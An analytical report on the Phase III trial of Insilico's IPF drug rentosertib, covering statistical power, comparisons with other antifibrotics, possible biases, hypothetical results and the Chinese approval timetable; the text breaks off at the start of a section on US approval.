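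The trial's primary analysis was less decisive because it pooled the two doses. The estimated difference was 62.3 mL, with an interval from −6.1 to 115.7 mL and a 98.5% probability that deupirfenidone was better than placebo. Those figures are slightly inconsistent, since an interval of that kind that extends below zero should leave more than 1.5% of the probability below zero. The drug also wasn't clearly easier to tolerate than pirfenidone. Adverse events led 18.8% of patients on the higher dose to stop treatment, compared with 17.5% on pirfenidone and 12.3% on placebo. PureTech Health, the developer, has chosen the higher dose for Phase III and proposed a trial comparing it directly with pirfenidone.

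Besides the two competing Phase III trials already under way in China, a Chinese developer is testing sufenidone, another reworked version of pirfenidone. The combined Phase II/III trial has 210 patients, who start on one of two doses or placebo (Novara et al.). An interim analysis at 26 weeks determines the better dose, which is then used for a 52-week treatment period.

Fernando Martinez, who co-authored the admilparant Phase II study, told CHEST Physician that he expected treatment of pulmonary fibrosis to become more like cancer care, with several drugs that doctors can combine. If he is right, more and more patients will have other drugs to take instead of rentosertib or alongside it.

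### Why the figures cannot be subtracted from one another

These published results don't show which drug works better. Patients on nintedanib in INPULSIS-1 lost 115 mL in a year, as did patients on the higher dose of nerandomilast in FIBRONEER-IPF, so the drugs would seem equally good. But compared with placebo in the same trial, nintedanib reduced the loss by 125 mL and nerandomilast by only 69 mL, which would make nintedanib better by 56 mL.

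Comparing only the drug groups ignores how fast the patients would have declined without the drug, which varies a great deal even within one trial. *Effect of Nerandomilast in US Patients with Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that American patients on placebo in FIBRONEER-IPF lost 257.9 mL in 52 weeks. Americans made up about a sixth of the trial, so placebo patients elsewhere must have lost roughly 169 mL on average. This gap of nearly 90 mL is larger than the effect of the drug. Chance probably contributed, because the American subgroup was small, but all these patients followed the same protocol. Placebo decline could easily differ by more between two trials run a decade apart with different entry rules.

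Comparing treatment differences is better, because each drug is measured against patients from its own trial, but it still isn't a fair comparison. The placebo patients in INPULSIS took no antifibrotic, while most of those in FIBRONEER-IPF did, so nerandomilast had to improve on treatment that was already working. Its benefit in American patients was 131.7 mL, almost twice the overall figure, perhaps because they were losing more lung function to begin with. Quoting that figure alone would make nerandomilast look as good as nintedanib.

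The trials also measured decline differently. INPULSIS reported slopes, FIBRONEER-IPF reported the change from the start to week 52, and TETON-1 reported the median patient's change. The choice of measure can change the results considerably. ASCEND's headline result was a loss of 428 mL on placebo and 235 mL on pirfenidone, a difference of 193 mL. When King and colleagues fitted slopes to the same patients' readings, the losses were 262 and 122 mL, a difference of 140 mL.

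Most of that discrepancy arises because the headline calculation gave patients who died an FVC of zero. About 7% of the placebo group died, and if each death counts as a loss of some 2,500 mL, the deaths add about 180 mL to the group's average loss. There is a case for this, since leaving out the dead would make a drug that killed people look better than it was. But the resulting figure mixes survival with lung function, so it can't be compared directly with one from a trial that handled deaths differently.

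Even within one trial, subtracting one group's median from the other's may not give the reported treatment difference. In TETON-1, the medians are 152.9 mL apart, but the reported difference is 130.1 mL. The reported figure is probably an estimate of the typical difference between a patient on the drug and one on placebo, which need not equal the difference between the medians.

Finally, each result carries its own uncertainty, and the uncertainties add up. The standard errors are about 24 mL for INPULSIS-1 and 20 mL for FIBRONEER-IPF, so the standard error of the 56 mL gap between the two drugs is

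√(24² + 20²) ≈ 31 mL

The plausible range is about −5 to 118 mL. Because that range includes zero, the trials could not have shown that nintedanib was better, even if they had been identical in every other respect.

The same caution applies to comparing rentosertib's 118.7 mL in Phase IIa with nintedanib's similar-looking result in INPULSIS-1. Rentosertib's figure is a 12-week change in a group of 18, while nintedanib's is a yearly rate in a trial of more than 500 people.

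ELEVATE-IPF supplemented its small placebo group with placebo patients from ASCEND, INPULSIS and TOMORROW, using a method that gives the older data less weight if they disagree with the new. The data agreed well, with a combined estimate of a 110.7 mL loss over 26 weeks, compared with 112.5 mL for the trial's own placebo patients. Combining the data worked because none of those patients were taking another antifibrotic. It would be much harder to justify for a trial in which only some patients were taking one.

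The reliable way to rank two drugs is to randomise patients between them, as PureTech proposes to do. Such trials have to be large, because two working drugs differ from each other by less than either differs from placebo. If rentosertib reduced the yearly loss of FVC by 30 mL more than nerandomilast did, and FVC varied as much as in FIBRONEER-IPF, a trial would need about 1,300 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In total, that is about eight times as many patients as Insilico is recruiting now.

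## How to read the result

Bristol Myers Squibb gave no effect size when it announced in October that admilparant had succeeded in Phase III. Johnson notes that the company also left out all secondary results and the share of patients on background treatment. Insilico's first announcement, expected around December 2029, may be just as brief. If it says only that rentosertib met its primary endpoint, readers will know that FVC fell more slowly on the drug than on placebo, by a margin that chance is unlikely to explain. Showing that rentosertib is better than existing drugs, or that it can halt or reverse the disease, would take different evidence.

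### What the trial can and cannot show

GENESIS-IPF-3 tests whether rentosertib preserves FVC better than placebo. *The future of clinical trials in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Spagnolo and Maher, 2024) describes an analysis of 1,819 patients from ten IPF trials, in which each 2.5% relative fall in FVC over three months was associated with a 15% higher risk of death. But this association doesn't prove that a drug that preserves FVC will prevent deaths. Nerandomilast, for example, preserved FVC but didn't reduce the combined count of flare-ups, hospital stays and deaths in its trial.

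In July, Zhavoronkov hoped to "outperform the standard of care", Proffitt reported. A placebo-controlled trial could support only a limited version of that claim, and only if every patient also took an approved antifibrotic. Success would then be a reason to add rentosertib to standard care, but not to replace an older drug with it.

A trial like the one PureTech plans for deupirfenidone could test the full claim. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Trial to Evaluate the Efficacy and Safety of LYT-100 (Deupirfenidone)* describes a double-blind comparison with pirfenidone in 1,100 patients, who take no other antifibrotic and stay on their assigned drug for at least 52 weeks. If yearly FVC changes have a standard deviation of 250 to 300 mL, that trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 42 to 51 mL between the two drugs. Insilico would need a trial of similar size to compare rentosertib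 with nintedanib or nerandomilast.

Such a trial would also need to hide which drug each patient was taking, since rentosertib is a once-daily tablet and the other two drugs are taken twice a day. Investigators can do this by giving every patient both treatments, one real and one a dummy. *Pamufetinib (TAS-115) for chronic fibrosing interstitial lung diseases with a progressive phenotype* (Okuda, Nishioka and colleagues, 2026) used this method to compare pamufetinib with nintedanib or pirfenidone. However, its control patients continued a drug they had already taken for at least 90 days, which gave the older drugs an advantage. None of these control patients stopped because of adverse events, while about 12% of those who switched to pamufetinib did. PureTech avoids this problem by excluding anyone who has ever taken either of the drugs it is comparing.

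Zhavoronkov also hoped to "show a disease modifying effect", and his colleague Carol Satler told AJMC (2024) that the Phase IIa results suggested a possible role in "disease regression". Healthy people also lose lung volume as they age, so a drug could halt IPF without reducing FVC loss to zero. Patients on the higher dose of deupirfenidone in ELEVATE-IPF lost FVC at a rate of about 43 mL a year. PureTech considers this typical of healthy older adults, according to Pulmonary Fibrosis News' *Deupirfenidone may stabilize lung function in IPF*.

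By that standard, a yearly loss of about 40 mL on rentosertib would look as if the disease had stopped progressing. But with 160 patients on the drug and a standard deviation of 275 mL, the 95% confidence interval for the loss would run from about zero to 83 mL. The average would also be a 40 mL loss if half the patients gained 100 mL and the other half lost 180 mL, even though the disease was still progressing in half of them.

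Showing reversal requires even stronger evidence: FVC that stays above its starting level for the whole year, better DLCO, and less scarring on lung scans. BEACON-IPF, the abandoned trial of bexotegrast, was designed to measure the extent of scarring on CT scans. Insilico's announced endpoints don't include scans.

Even favourable scans would not prove that a drug helps patients. Bexotegrast reduced the signal from a collagen-detecting scan by 20% in a 12-week trial, according to *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*, but it later failed in BEACON-IPF.

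### How large an effect the trial can detect

Statistical power is the chance that a trial detects a real effect of a given size. The calculation assumes 160 patients per group because Insilico has not announced the allocation ratio.

A realistic standard deviation for the yearly change in FVC is 250 to 300 mL. *Design of a phase III, double-blind, randomised, placebo-controlled trial of BI 1015550* (Richeldi, Azuma and colleagues, 2023) describes nerandomilast's trial, which was planned with 321 patients per group for 90% power to detect a 74 mL difference. Those numbers imply a standard deviation of about 290 mL, and the trial's results imply about 275 mL.

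For rentosertib, the standard error of the treatment difference would be

standard deviation × √(1/160 + 1/160) ≈ 0.112 × standard deviation

or 28 to 34 mL. To be statistically significant, the measured difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors, which is 55 to 66 mL. A drug whose true effect was exactly at that threshold would fail half the time, because luck is as likely to lower the measured difference as to raise it. For 80% power the true effect must be 2.80 standard errors, and for 90% power 3.24.

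The last column of the table shows the same calculation if a fifth of the patients provide no usable data.

| | 160 patients per group | 128 patients per group |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest measured difference that is significant | 55 to 66 mL | 61 to 74 mL |
| True effect needed for 80% power | 78 to 94 mL | 88 to 105 mL |
| True effect needed for 90% power | 91 to 109 mL | 101 to 122 mL |

If a fifth of the rentosertib group stops taking the drug but keeps attending breathing tests, the trial loses no precision, but the group's average benefit shrinks. For the trial to have 80% power, rentosertib would then have to preserve about 98 to 117 mL in the rest of the group.

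The next table gives the chance of a significant result for several possible sizes of the drug's true effect. The comparisons with other drugs indicate only the size of the effect, because those trials enrolled different patients.

| True effect | Comparable figure | Power, 160 per group | Power, 128 per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 mL | A modest added benefit | 22% to 30% | 19% to 25% |
| 69 mL | Nerandomilast at 52 weeks | 54% to 69% | 45% to 60% |
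| 94 mL | Nintedanib in INPULSIS-2 | 80% to 92% | 71% to 85% |
| 119 mL | Rentosertib's 12-week gap, if it lasted but did not grow | 94% to 99% | 89% to 97% |
| 125 mL | Nintedanib in INPULSIS-1 | 96% to 99% | 92% to 98% |

The trial is therefore large enough to detect an effect like nintedanib's, but it could easily miss a smaller one like nerandomilast's. This is a weakness because early benefits in IPF tend to shrink in larger trials, and some patients may already be taking an antifibrotic.

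A failed trial also would not prove that rentosertib doesn't work. With a standard deviation of 275 mL, a measured difference of 50 mL would have a confidence interval of about −10 to 110 mL. That range includes both no benefit and a benefit larger than nerandomilast's.

Pamrevlumab's Phase III trial shows that the result can be much less precise. The trial had 356 patients, close to the size of rentosertib's, and measured a difference of 70 mL, almost the same as nerandomilast's. But MIMS's *Pamrevlumab of little benefit in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* reports a confidence interval of −60 to 190 mL. That implies an effective standard deviation of about 600 mL, twice the upper figure assumed here. Only 77.8% of patients completed the trial and about 13% died, so the method used to account for missing readings may have added much of the variation. With the same variation, rentosertib would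 need a true effect of about 188 mL for 80% power. Spagnolo and Maher conclude that developers should plan Phase III trials around conservative estimates of benefit, so that they don't miss a smaller benefit.

If the trial succeeds, the published difference may be larger than the true effect. Suppose the true effect is 69 mL and the standard deviation is 275 mL. The trial would succeed only if the measured difference were above about 60 mL. Because that threshold excludes the lower results, the successful ones would average about 88 mL, more than a quarter above the true effect.

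The trial has less power to detect an effect on the events that matter most to patients, such as death. At the death rate in FIBRONEER-IPF, about 20 of the 320 patients would die within a year. The difference in deaths would then be statistically significant only if the hazard ratio were below about 0.42, meaning that rentosertib cut the death rate by more than half.

Disease progression is more common, but still too rare for a trial of this size to detect a treatment effect reliably. In Oldham et al., 29.6% of patients on the higher dose of nerandomilast died or lost more than 10 percentage points of predicted FVC, compared with 38.9% on placebo (hazard ratio 0.75, 95% confidence interval 0.59 to 0.95). A trial with 320 patients would have at best about a one-in-three chance of detecting that effect, so a missed secondary endpoint would be only weak evidence against rentosertib.

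### What could distort the result

A larger trial reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't correct a bias that favours one group. Dropout is a concern for rentosertib because a third of the patients on 60 mg once a day did not complete Phase IIa. The FIBRONEER-IPF investigators asked people who stopped treatment to keep attending visits, which is the best protection against bias from dropout. For readings that are still missing, Richeldi and colleagues planned a "tipping-point" analysis. Statisticians assume that the missing patients did as well as similar patients who stayed, then assume steadily worse outcomes for them until the result is no longer significant.

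Suppose rentosertib's measured benefit is 90 mL and a fifth of the drug group leaves early. With a standard deviation of 275 mL, the result would stop being significant if the benefit fell to about 60 mL. That would happen if each missing patient had lost an extra 150 mL, because 0.2 × 150 = 30. Patients who left because they were getting worse might well have lost that much more. If only 5% had left, each would have to have lost an extra 600 mL, which is much less plausible.

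How the analysis handles deaths can change the result even more. Suppose 5% of patients die on rentosertib and 10% on placebo. An analysis based on slopes can use each patient's readings up to death, so the difference in deaths may add little or nothing to the FVC benefit. FIBRONEER-IPF's main analysis gave patients who died a value at the tenth percentile, worse than about nine in ten observed values. With a standard deviation of 275 mL, that method would add about 18 mL to rentosertib's benefit. Setting FVC to zero at death, as ASCEND did, would add about 115 mL. Insilico should therefore report deaths separately and show the FVC result under more than one method.

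A few extreme readings can also create an apparent benefit, as they did in zinpentraxin alfa's Phase II trial. Spagnolo and Maher report that the benefit disappeared once researchers excluded three patients with declines of more than 2,000 mL a year. In a placebo group of 160, each such patient would increase the average loss by about 11 mL. Readers can check for this by comparing the average change with the median, which a few extreme values barely affect.

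Independent reviewers can catch many bad readings before the analysis. The BEACON-IPF protocol called for a central review of every breathing test (Wuyts, Lancaster and colleagues, 2026, *Bexotegrast for treatment of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (BEACON-IPF)*). Pamufetinib's developer also supplied the measuring equipment. Both precautions would suit rentosertib's trial, which has 47 centres. Insilico could also repeat the analysis leaving out one centre at a time, to check that no single centre accounts for the result.

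Centres may also differ in what they call a flare-up. This may have happened in FIBRONEER-IPF, where investigators reported flare-ups and hospital stays without independent review, whereas BEACON-IPF planned to have such events reviewed. Inconsistent reporting could affect rentosertib's secondary endpoint of time to progression if the definition of progression includes these events.

Patients who start another antifibrotic during the trial would probably narrow the gap between the groups only slightly. FIBRONEER-IPF allowed this after 12 weeks for patients who had no background treatment, and BEACON-IPF allowed it at any time. If 20% of the placebo group and 5% of the rentosertib group started nintedanib halfway through, and it preserved 50 mL of FVC in each of them by the end of the year, the gap would shrink by 0.15 × 50 = 7.5 mL. That is likely to matter only if the result is close.

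Changes to existing treatment may matter more. Ziritaxestat's developers discovered only after Phase III had begun that the drug interacted with nintedanib. Patients on high-dose ziritaxestat had to reduce or interrupt nintedanib more often, and Spagnolo and Maher think the interaction was probably an important contributor to the failure. The problem was more pronounced in the trial with the higher proportion of Asian patients.

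Rentosertib and nintedanib can both cause diarrhoea and abnormal liver tests, so patients might cut back on nintedanib to tolerate rentosertib. If they did, the trial would measure rentosertib's benefit minus the benefit lost by taking less nintedanib. To interpret the result, doctors would need to know how often patients in each group reduced or stopped their background treatment.

Side effects can also reveal who is taking the drug. Among FIBRONEER-IPF patients without background treatment, diarrhoea was more than three times as common on the higher dose of nerandomilast as on placebo. If the two groups were equal in size, a patient with diarrhoea who guessed "drug" would be right about 78% of the time. Liver tests could give rentosertib's investigators similar clues. Such guesses could bias a breathing test that depends on the patient's effort.

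The pamufetinib trial shows how hard it can be to tell whether this has happened. Rash affected 29% of patients on the higher dose and 10% of the control group. Among people with IPF, those on the higher dose who developed a drug-related skin problem tended to lose FVC more slowly than the control group. They may have guessed their treatment and tried harder on the breathing test, or they may have had more of the drug in their blood.

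Insilico can limit the risk by not telling the staff who run the breathing tests about patients' side effects or liver results. It could also ask patients near the end of the trial which treatment they think they received, although some may guess "drug" only because they feel better. An improvement on CT scans would be more reassuring, because scans depend much less on the patient's effort.

### Three hypothetical results

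The table shows three hypothetical outcomes. Each assumes 160 patients per group, a standard deviation of 275 mL and an average loss of 190 mL a year on placebo. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for rentosertib.

| | Clear success | Small but significant effect | FVC benefit with liver harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| FVC change per year | −70 and −190 mL | −125 and −190 mL | −90 and −190 mL |
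| Treatment difference (95% confidence interval) | 120 mL (60 to 180) | 65 mL (5 to 125) | 100 mL (40 to 160) |
| Disease progression | 22% and 34% | 29% and 34% | 25% and 34% |
| Missing later FVC readings on rentosertib | 10% | 15% | 20% |
| Stopped because of adverse events | 12% and 9% | 14% and 9% | 24% and 9% |
| Liver enzymes at least three times the limit | 4% and 2% | 5% and 2% | 15% and 2% |
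| Raised enzymes together with raised bilirubin | None | None | 3 patients and none |

A 120 mL difference would be a clear success and strong evidence that rentosertib slows the loss of lung function. It would become non-significant only if the patients with missing data had each lost about 600 mL more than expected. Fewer patients would also have progressed, which makes it less likely that the benefit came from patients blowing harder during the breathing test.

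This result still would not show that rentosertib is as good as nintedanib, even though nintedanib's benefit in INPULSIS-1 was 125 mL. It also would not show that rentosertib halts the disease. The drug group's yearly loss of 70 mL would have a confidence interval of about 27 to 113 mL, so the true loss could be close to normal ageing or well above it. FVC readings from each visit would help show whether the gap between the groups was still widening at week 52 or came from a single early gain.

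If the trial finds **a small but significant effect**, Insilico could truthfully announce that rentosertib met its primary endpoint and reduced FVC decline by 34%. But the true benefit could be as little as 5 mL a year, which no patient would notice. The result would no longer be significant if the patients with missing data had each lost only about 30 mL more than expected. Two extreme declines in the placebo group could also account for the significant result.

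A relative reduction can make weak evidence sound strong. Bristol Myers described admilparant's Phase II result as a 62% relative reduction in lung function decline. Johnson gives the difference as 1.4 percentage points of predicted FVC, with a confidence interval of −0.1 to 3.0, so the data were also compatible with no benefit.

Background treatment would affect how useful a 65 mL benefit was. If most patients were already taking nintedanib or pirfenidone, rentosertib might be a worthwhile addition, much like nerandomilast. If none were, it would look like a weak alternative to existing drugs. In either case, a second trial would be the best way to find out whether the effect was real.

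A 100 mL FVC benefit would be convincing on its own, but three patients with raised liver enzymes and bilirubin would be a serious warning. If doctors could find no cause other than the drug, these cases would meet the criterion known as Hy's law. As a rule of thumb, at least one in ten such patients dies of liver failure or needs a transplant.

Three cases among 160 patients is 1.9%, which would mean roughly two deaths or transplants for every 1,000 people treated. This estimate is very uncertain because the true rate of such cases could be from about 0.4% to 5%. In FIBRONEER-IPF, about 80 in 1,000 placebo patients died per year. If rentosertib prevented a tenth of those deaths, it would prevent more deaths than its liver effects would cause, based on the central estimate of liver harm. But a trial of this size could not show whether the drug prevented any deaths.

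The decision would then depend on whether doctors could use the drug more safely. Regular blood tests might be enough if the injuries appeared in the first few months and resolved after patients stopped treatment. If nearly all the cases were in people also taking nintedanib, doctors could avoid that combination. A patient who tolerates nerandomilast would have little reason to accept the liver risk of switching. Someone whose lungs are still getting worse on the available drugs might accept it, but the trial could show whether rentosertib helps such patients only if it had included them.

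## Approval in China

GENESIS-IPF-3 is taking place entirely in China, so the first decision on rentosertib will probably come from the Chinese regulator. The CDE reviews the evidence, and its parent body, the NMPA, decides. The main rules are in the State Administration for Market Regulation's *药品注册管理办法* (2020), or Drug Registration Measures. They set time limits in working days. China has about 248 of these a year, so a 130-day limit is more than six months.

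### Permission to run the trial

A company that wants to test a new drug in China applies to the CDE and may begin if the CDE doesn't object within 60 working days. Companies once needed separate permission for each phase, but since 2015 a single "umbrella approval" has covered them all. According to Insilico Medicine's draft prospectus, the Phase IIa trial ran under an umbrella approval from the NMPA. That approval probably covers Phase III as well.

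Under such a permission, a company can move to a later phase without a new approval from the CDE. It needs an ethics committee to approve the new protocol, and it must send the protocol and supporting data to the CDE. The start of Phase III is therefore weak evidence of the CDE's view of rentosertib. So is the trial's entry on the CDE's public platform, because every sponsor must register there before enrolling anyone.

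The CDE's opinion matters more in the talks that companies can request at key points, including the end of Phase II. In November 2024, Insilico would not confirm the size of its next trial until it had spoken to regulators, GEN reported. Ren's later remark that the CDE let the company skip Phase IIb suggests that the talks went well. But Insilico has not published the advice it received, so it is unclear whether the CDE was content with the dose or agreed that one successful trial would be enough. Even if it was satisfied on both points, the CDE could still decide against recommending approval after reviewing the results.

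While the trial is running, Insilico must report serious unexpected reactions to the drug, and the CDE can require changes to the protocol or stop the trial.

### What the breakthrough designation means

The CDE proposed rentosertib for breakthrough therapy designation in April 2025 and added it to the list in May, after a short period for objections. The designation is one of four expedited programmes for drugs in China, according to a summary of the NMPA's *Work Procedures for the Review of Breakthrough Therapies (Trial)* (2020).

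To qualify, a drug must treat a disease that is life-threatening or seriously affects quality of life. There must also be no effective treatment, or the company must have enough evidence that its drug is clearly better than existing ones, according to the English text in China Services Info's *Provisions for Drug Registration* (2022). Nintedanib and pirfenidone were already on sale in China when rentosertib received the designation, but the CDE may have considered them inadequate because they only slow IPF. There was no evidence that rentosertib was better than either drug, since the Phase IIa trial compared it only with placebo.

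In its *Annual Report 2025*, Insilico Medicine credits the Phase IIa data for the designation. In its 2026 interim report, the company calls the published results "definitive clinical evidence" that its AI-driven approach is effective. But the draft prospectus, which gives fuller figures than the company's press releases, shows that none of the three regimens had a statistically significant effect on FVC.

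| Difference from placebo at 12 weeks (standard error) | 30 mg once a day | 30 mg twice a day | 60 mg once a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| FVC | −16 mL (63) | +28 mL (64) | +97 mL (70) |
| DLCO, percentage points of expected value | +2.0 (2.8) | −3.5 (3.0) | +2.5 (3.8) |
| Six-minute walking distance | +24 m (18) | 0 m (18) | −8 m (20) |

These differences come from a statistical model, which is why the FVC benefit at 60 mg is smaller than the 118.7 mL gap between the raw averages. The model's estimate of that benefit is only 1.4 standard errors from zero. If the drug did nothing, a difference at least that large in either direction would occur about 16% of the time. The DLCO result at 60 mg is also favourable but well within the range of chance, so it adds little evidence that more of the lung was working.

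The prospectus is less reassuring about safety than the summary in the published paper. Five of the 54 patients on rentosertib had a serious adverse event that the investigators attributed to treatment, compared with none of the 17 on placebo. Given the group sizes, chance alone would put all five in the rentosertib groups about 24% of the time. One patient taking 30 mg twice a day died; the investigators considered the death unrelated to the drug.

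If the CDE saw the same figures, it gave the designation to a promising drug without statistical proof that it worked. That is reasonable for a programme meant for drugs still in testing, but the designation shouldn't count as further evidence of benefit, because it is mostly based on the Phase IIa result.

The designation lets Insilico request meetings with the CDE at important stages and submit partial results, and the CDE will comment on the company's plans for the next study. It also makes rentosertib eligible for a faster review later, but does not lower the standard of evidence for approval. The CDE can end the designation if rentosertib no longer qualifies, which could happen if better treatments become available first. China has approved nerandomilast since rentosertib joined the programme.

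### Whether one trial can be enough

Chinese rules do not set a minimum number of Phase III trials. They require the regulator to assess safety, efficacy and quality based on current science, so one convincing trial can be enough. Nerandomilast is a useful precedent because the evidence for it in IPF came from one Phase III trial and a smaller Phase II trial, though that Phase III trial was nearly four times the size of Insilico's.

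A barely significant result would be a weak basis for approval on a single trial. A drug that does nothing has a one-in-40 chance of showing a significant benefit in one trial, and a one-in-1,600 chance of doing so in both of two independent trials. For a single trial to reduce the risk of a false positive to one in 1,600, the measured difference would have to be about 3.2 standard errors. In GENESIS-IPF-3 that would be roughly 90 to 108 mL, assuming equal groups and the usual variation in FVC, compared with 55 to 66 mL for ordinary significance. The CDE need not apply the stricter threshold, but a result above it would be much harder to dispute.

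The small amount of safety data could be a harder problem. In the two Phase I trials and the Chinese Phase IIa trial, 152 people took rentosertib, and 98 of them were healthy volunteers. Phase III will add about 160 more if the groups are equal. If the drug caused liver failure in one person in 1,000, there would be about a 73% chance that none of these 312 people would have it. The open-label extension will help by following some patients for longer, and the NMPA could require further safety studies after approval.

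Insilico can use some foreign data to support the application, including data from its larger Phase I trial in New Zealand. Revised national regulations took effect on 15 May 2026, and 顾, 郑 and colleagues (2026) write in *全面修订！《药品管理法实施条例》核心条款解读* that these confirm China's acceptance of overseas trial data that meet Chinese requirements. The New Zealand trial also showed that patients could probably take the drug with or without food, which is useful for the label but can't make up for a weak Phase III result.

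### Priority review and conditional approval

Priority review shortens the CDE's time limit for assessing a new drug application (NDA) from 200 working days to 130. NMPA (2020) lists drugs in the breakthrough programme among those eligible, along with innovative drugs for rare diseases. Rentosertib could qualify on either ground; IPF is on China's 2018 national list of rare diseases. Insilico must discuss priority review with the CDE before applying for approval and then request it with the NDA.

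Conditional approval lets a company sell a drug before the evidence is complete. The drug must treat a life-threatening disease that has no effective treatment, and trial data must already show an effect that predicts a benefit to patients. The company must finish the remaining studies by a deadline, and the NMPA can cancel the approval if the company misses it or the results are poor.

Companies have used conditional approval mainly for cancer drugs. Wang, Zhao and colleagues counted 143 conditional approvals from 2020 to 2024 in *我国药品附条件批准程序实施进展* (2026). Many relied on surrogate endpoints (stand-in measures, as FVC is in IPF), and few had become regular approvals. The NMPA has since revised the procedure, saying in *国家药监局关于发布药品附条件批准上市申请审评审批工作程序的公告* (2026) that it wanted to strengthen supervision. The notice gave companies three months to ask for more time or a different confirmatory study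 if their conditional approvals had already expired.

Conditional approval looks unlikely for rentosertib. Three antifibrotics are approved in China, so Insilico would struggle to argue that IPF has no effective treatment. The Phase IIa evidence is also too weak to support it, so the company would need early results from Phase III.

At the planned pace of recruitment, the first 160 patients would finish their year of treatment around October 2028, about a year before the last ones. An analysis then would have only 80 patients per group. With a standard deviation of 275 mL, the groups would have to differ by at least 85 mL to reach the ordinary threshold for statistical significance, and statisticians normally set a stricter threshold for an early analysis. Releasing a good result could also damage the rest of the trial, because patients who suspected they were on placebo might leave to get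 the drug. Insilico's timetable does not include conditional approval, and waiting for the full result is the better plan.

### From application to decision

The NDA will contain the trial results and the tablets' manufacturing data. After a completeness check of up to five working days, CDE specialists review the medical, statistical and manufacturing evidence. The CDE normally sends the company all its questions at once. Insilico would have up to 80 working days to answer, and that time doesn't count towards the review limit. After Insilico answers, the limit increases by a third for an ordinary review or a quarter for a priority one.

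While reviewers assess an application for an innovative drug, inspectors visit the factory to check that it can make the product as described. They can also compare hospital records with the data in the application. In an ordinary review, they should finish the factory inspection at least 40 working days before the CDE's deadline. Priority applications move ahead in the queue for inspection and laboratory testing.

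A problem at one hospital would not necessarily ruin the trial. If the CDE excluded centres that had enrolled a tenth of the patients, the standard error of the FVC result would rise by only about 5%. That could still matter if the result was close to the threshold, and widespread record-keeping problems would be much more serious. Insilico has little experience of this stage, as none of its drugs had reached the market by May 2025, according to its draft prospectus.

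When the CDE has finished, the NMPA has 20 working days to make its decision and another 10 to issue the certificate.

### Does the company's timetable work?

Proffitt reports a timetable with the last patient enrolling by November 2028, initial results by December 2029, an NDA by March 2030 and approval by September 2030. Proffitt also gives September 2025 as the date of the first enrolment, which must be a mistake for 2026.

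**Recruitment** on schedule is achievable but leaves little room for delay. The plan requires about 12 patients a month for 26 months. At the Phase IIa pace, the 47 centres would enrol nearly 14 a month and finish in about 23 months. But the centres will not all open on the first day, and if they opened evenly over six months, recruitment would take about 26 months, as planned. If recruitment ran a quarter slower than planned, it would take almost nine months longer, and approval would move to mid-2031 even if everything else stayed on schedule.

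A patient who joins in late November 2028 will finish 52 weeks of treatment in late November 2029. That leaves about a month of the year to collect the last readings, correct errors in the data, reveal who took which treatment and run the analysis. The much smaller Phase IIa trial ended in August 2024 and, according to the draft prospectus, had its first results in October. The Phase III results are more likely to come in early 2030.

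To submit the NDA by March 2030, Insilico would then need to have almost everything else ready in advance. It can prepare the manufacturing and laboratory sections during the trial, but the full clinical report has to wait for the data.

The six months allowed for review are shorter than the official limits. There are about 126 working days from the end of March to the end of September 2030, and a priority review can take 130 before the NMPA begins its final decision. The table adds up the limits for an NDA submitted at the end of March, assuming each stage takes all the time available.

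| | Priority review | Ordinary review |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness check | 5 working days | 5 working days |
| CDE review | 130 | 200 |
| Decision and certificate | 30 | 30 |
| Total without questions | 165 | 235 |
| Approval without questions | Late November 2030 | March 2031 |
| Total with one full round of questions | 278 | 382 |
| Approval after questions | May 2031 | October 2031 |

If the trial succeeds and recruitment stays on schedule, approval in 2031 seems more realistic than approval in September 2030. The earlier date is possible because the review time limits are maximums, but the regulator would have to finish a priority review about 39 working days early and raise no questions that took long to answer. That is optimistic for a new drug with a new target and a possible liver problem. The CDE can also extend the limits in special circumstances.

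Insilico has also said that approval could take three to four years from launch, which would put it between July 2029 and July 2030 if counted from July 2026. The earlier date is impossible under the company's plan, because the last patients will still be taking their tablets then. The later date is two months before the company's target for approval.

Phase III also began about a year later than the target Zhavoronkov set in 2024 for the next trial. The company did meet its more recent target, announced in April 2026, of starting Phase III in the second half of the year.

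### The inhaled form

Insilico is also developing an inhaled solution of rentosertib. It applied to the CDE in January 2026 for permission to test this form and announced in April that it had received permission (Insilico Medicine, *Insilico’s Rentosertib Inhalation Solution Receives IND Clearance*, 2026). The planned Phase I trial will enrol about 80 people. Healthy volunteers will take single or repeated doses in a blinded comparison with placebo, and then people with IPF will take repeated doses with no placebo group. The trial aims to study safety and how the drug moves through the body, so it can't show whether inhaling rentosertib slows IPF.

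An inhaled form is attractive because it can put more of the drug in the lungs and less in the rest of the body. Insilico reports about 50 times as much exposure in the lungs as in the blood. That figure presumably comes from animals, since OINDPnews' *Insilico Medicine gets clearance for Phase 1 trial of rentosertib* (2026) found no sign on the company's website of earlier human trials of the inhaled form.

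Lower blood levels might help with the liver problems. In the New Zealand trial of the oral drug, one of 14 healthy volunteers taking 120 mg a day stopped because of a raised liver enzyme. Nobody in that group had IPF or needed nintedanib, so the case adds to the suspicion that rentosertib itself can affect the liver, though it is only one case, at twice the highest daily dose in Phase IIa.

The evidence of benefit so far comes from rats whose lungs researchers had scarred with the drug bleomycin. All four inhaled doses improved lung function, but only the two highest clearly reduced scarring and inflammation. Lung function could therefore improve without a clear reduction in scarring, which is also a reason for caution about FVC in patients. Four-week safety studies in rats and dogs found no harmful effects, but Insilico would need longer animal studies before giving people the inhaled form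 for a year.

Approval of the tablets would not cover the inhaled solution. The solution needs its own dose, manufacturing data and delivery device, and doctors would have to know whether it irritates the airways or fails to reach badly scarred parts of the lung. If GENESIS-IPF-3 succeeds, the inhaled form will look more promising because it has the same active ingredient. Insilico would still have to show that it works in patients, and is unlikely to do so before the regulator decides on the tablets, because Phase I has only just been cleared.

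## Approval in the United States and elsewhere

Insilico is not doing much to win approval for rentosertib outside China. It has an orphan drug designation from the FDA, a small American trial with no published results, and money set aside for a larger American trial that it has not started. If GENESIS-IPF-3 succeeds, the company could apply to the FDA with the Chinese data, but the agency would probably ask for another trial before approving the drug.

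### The orphan designation

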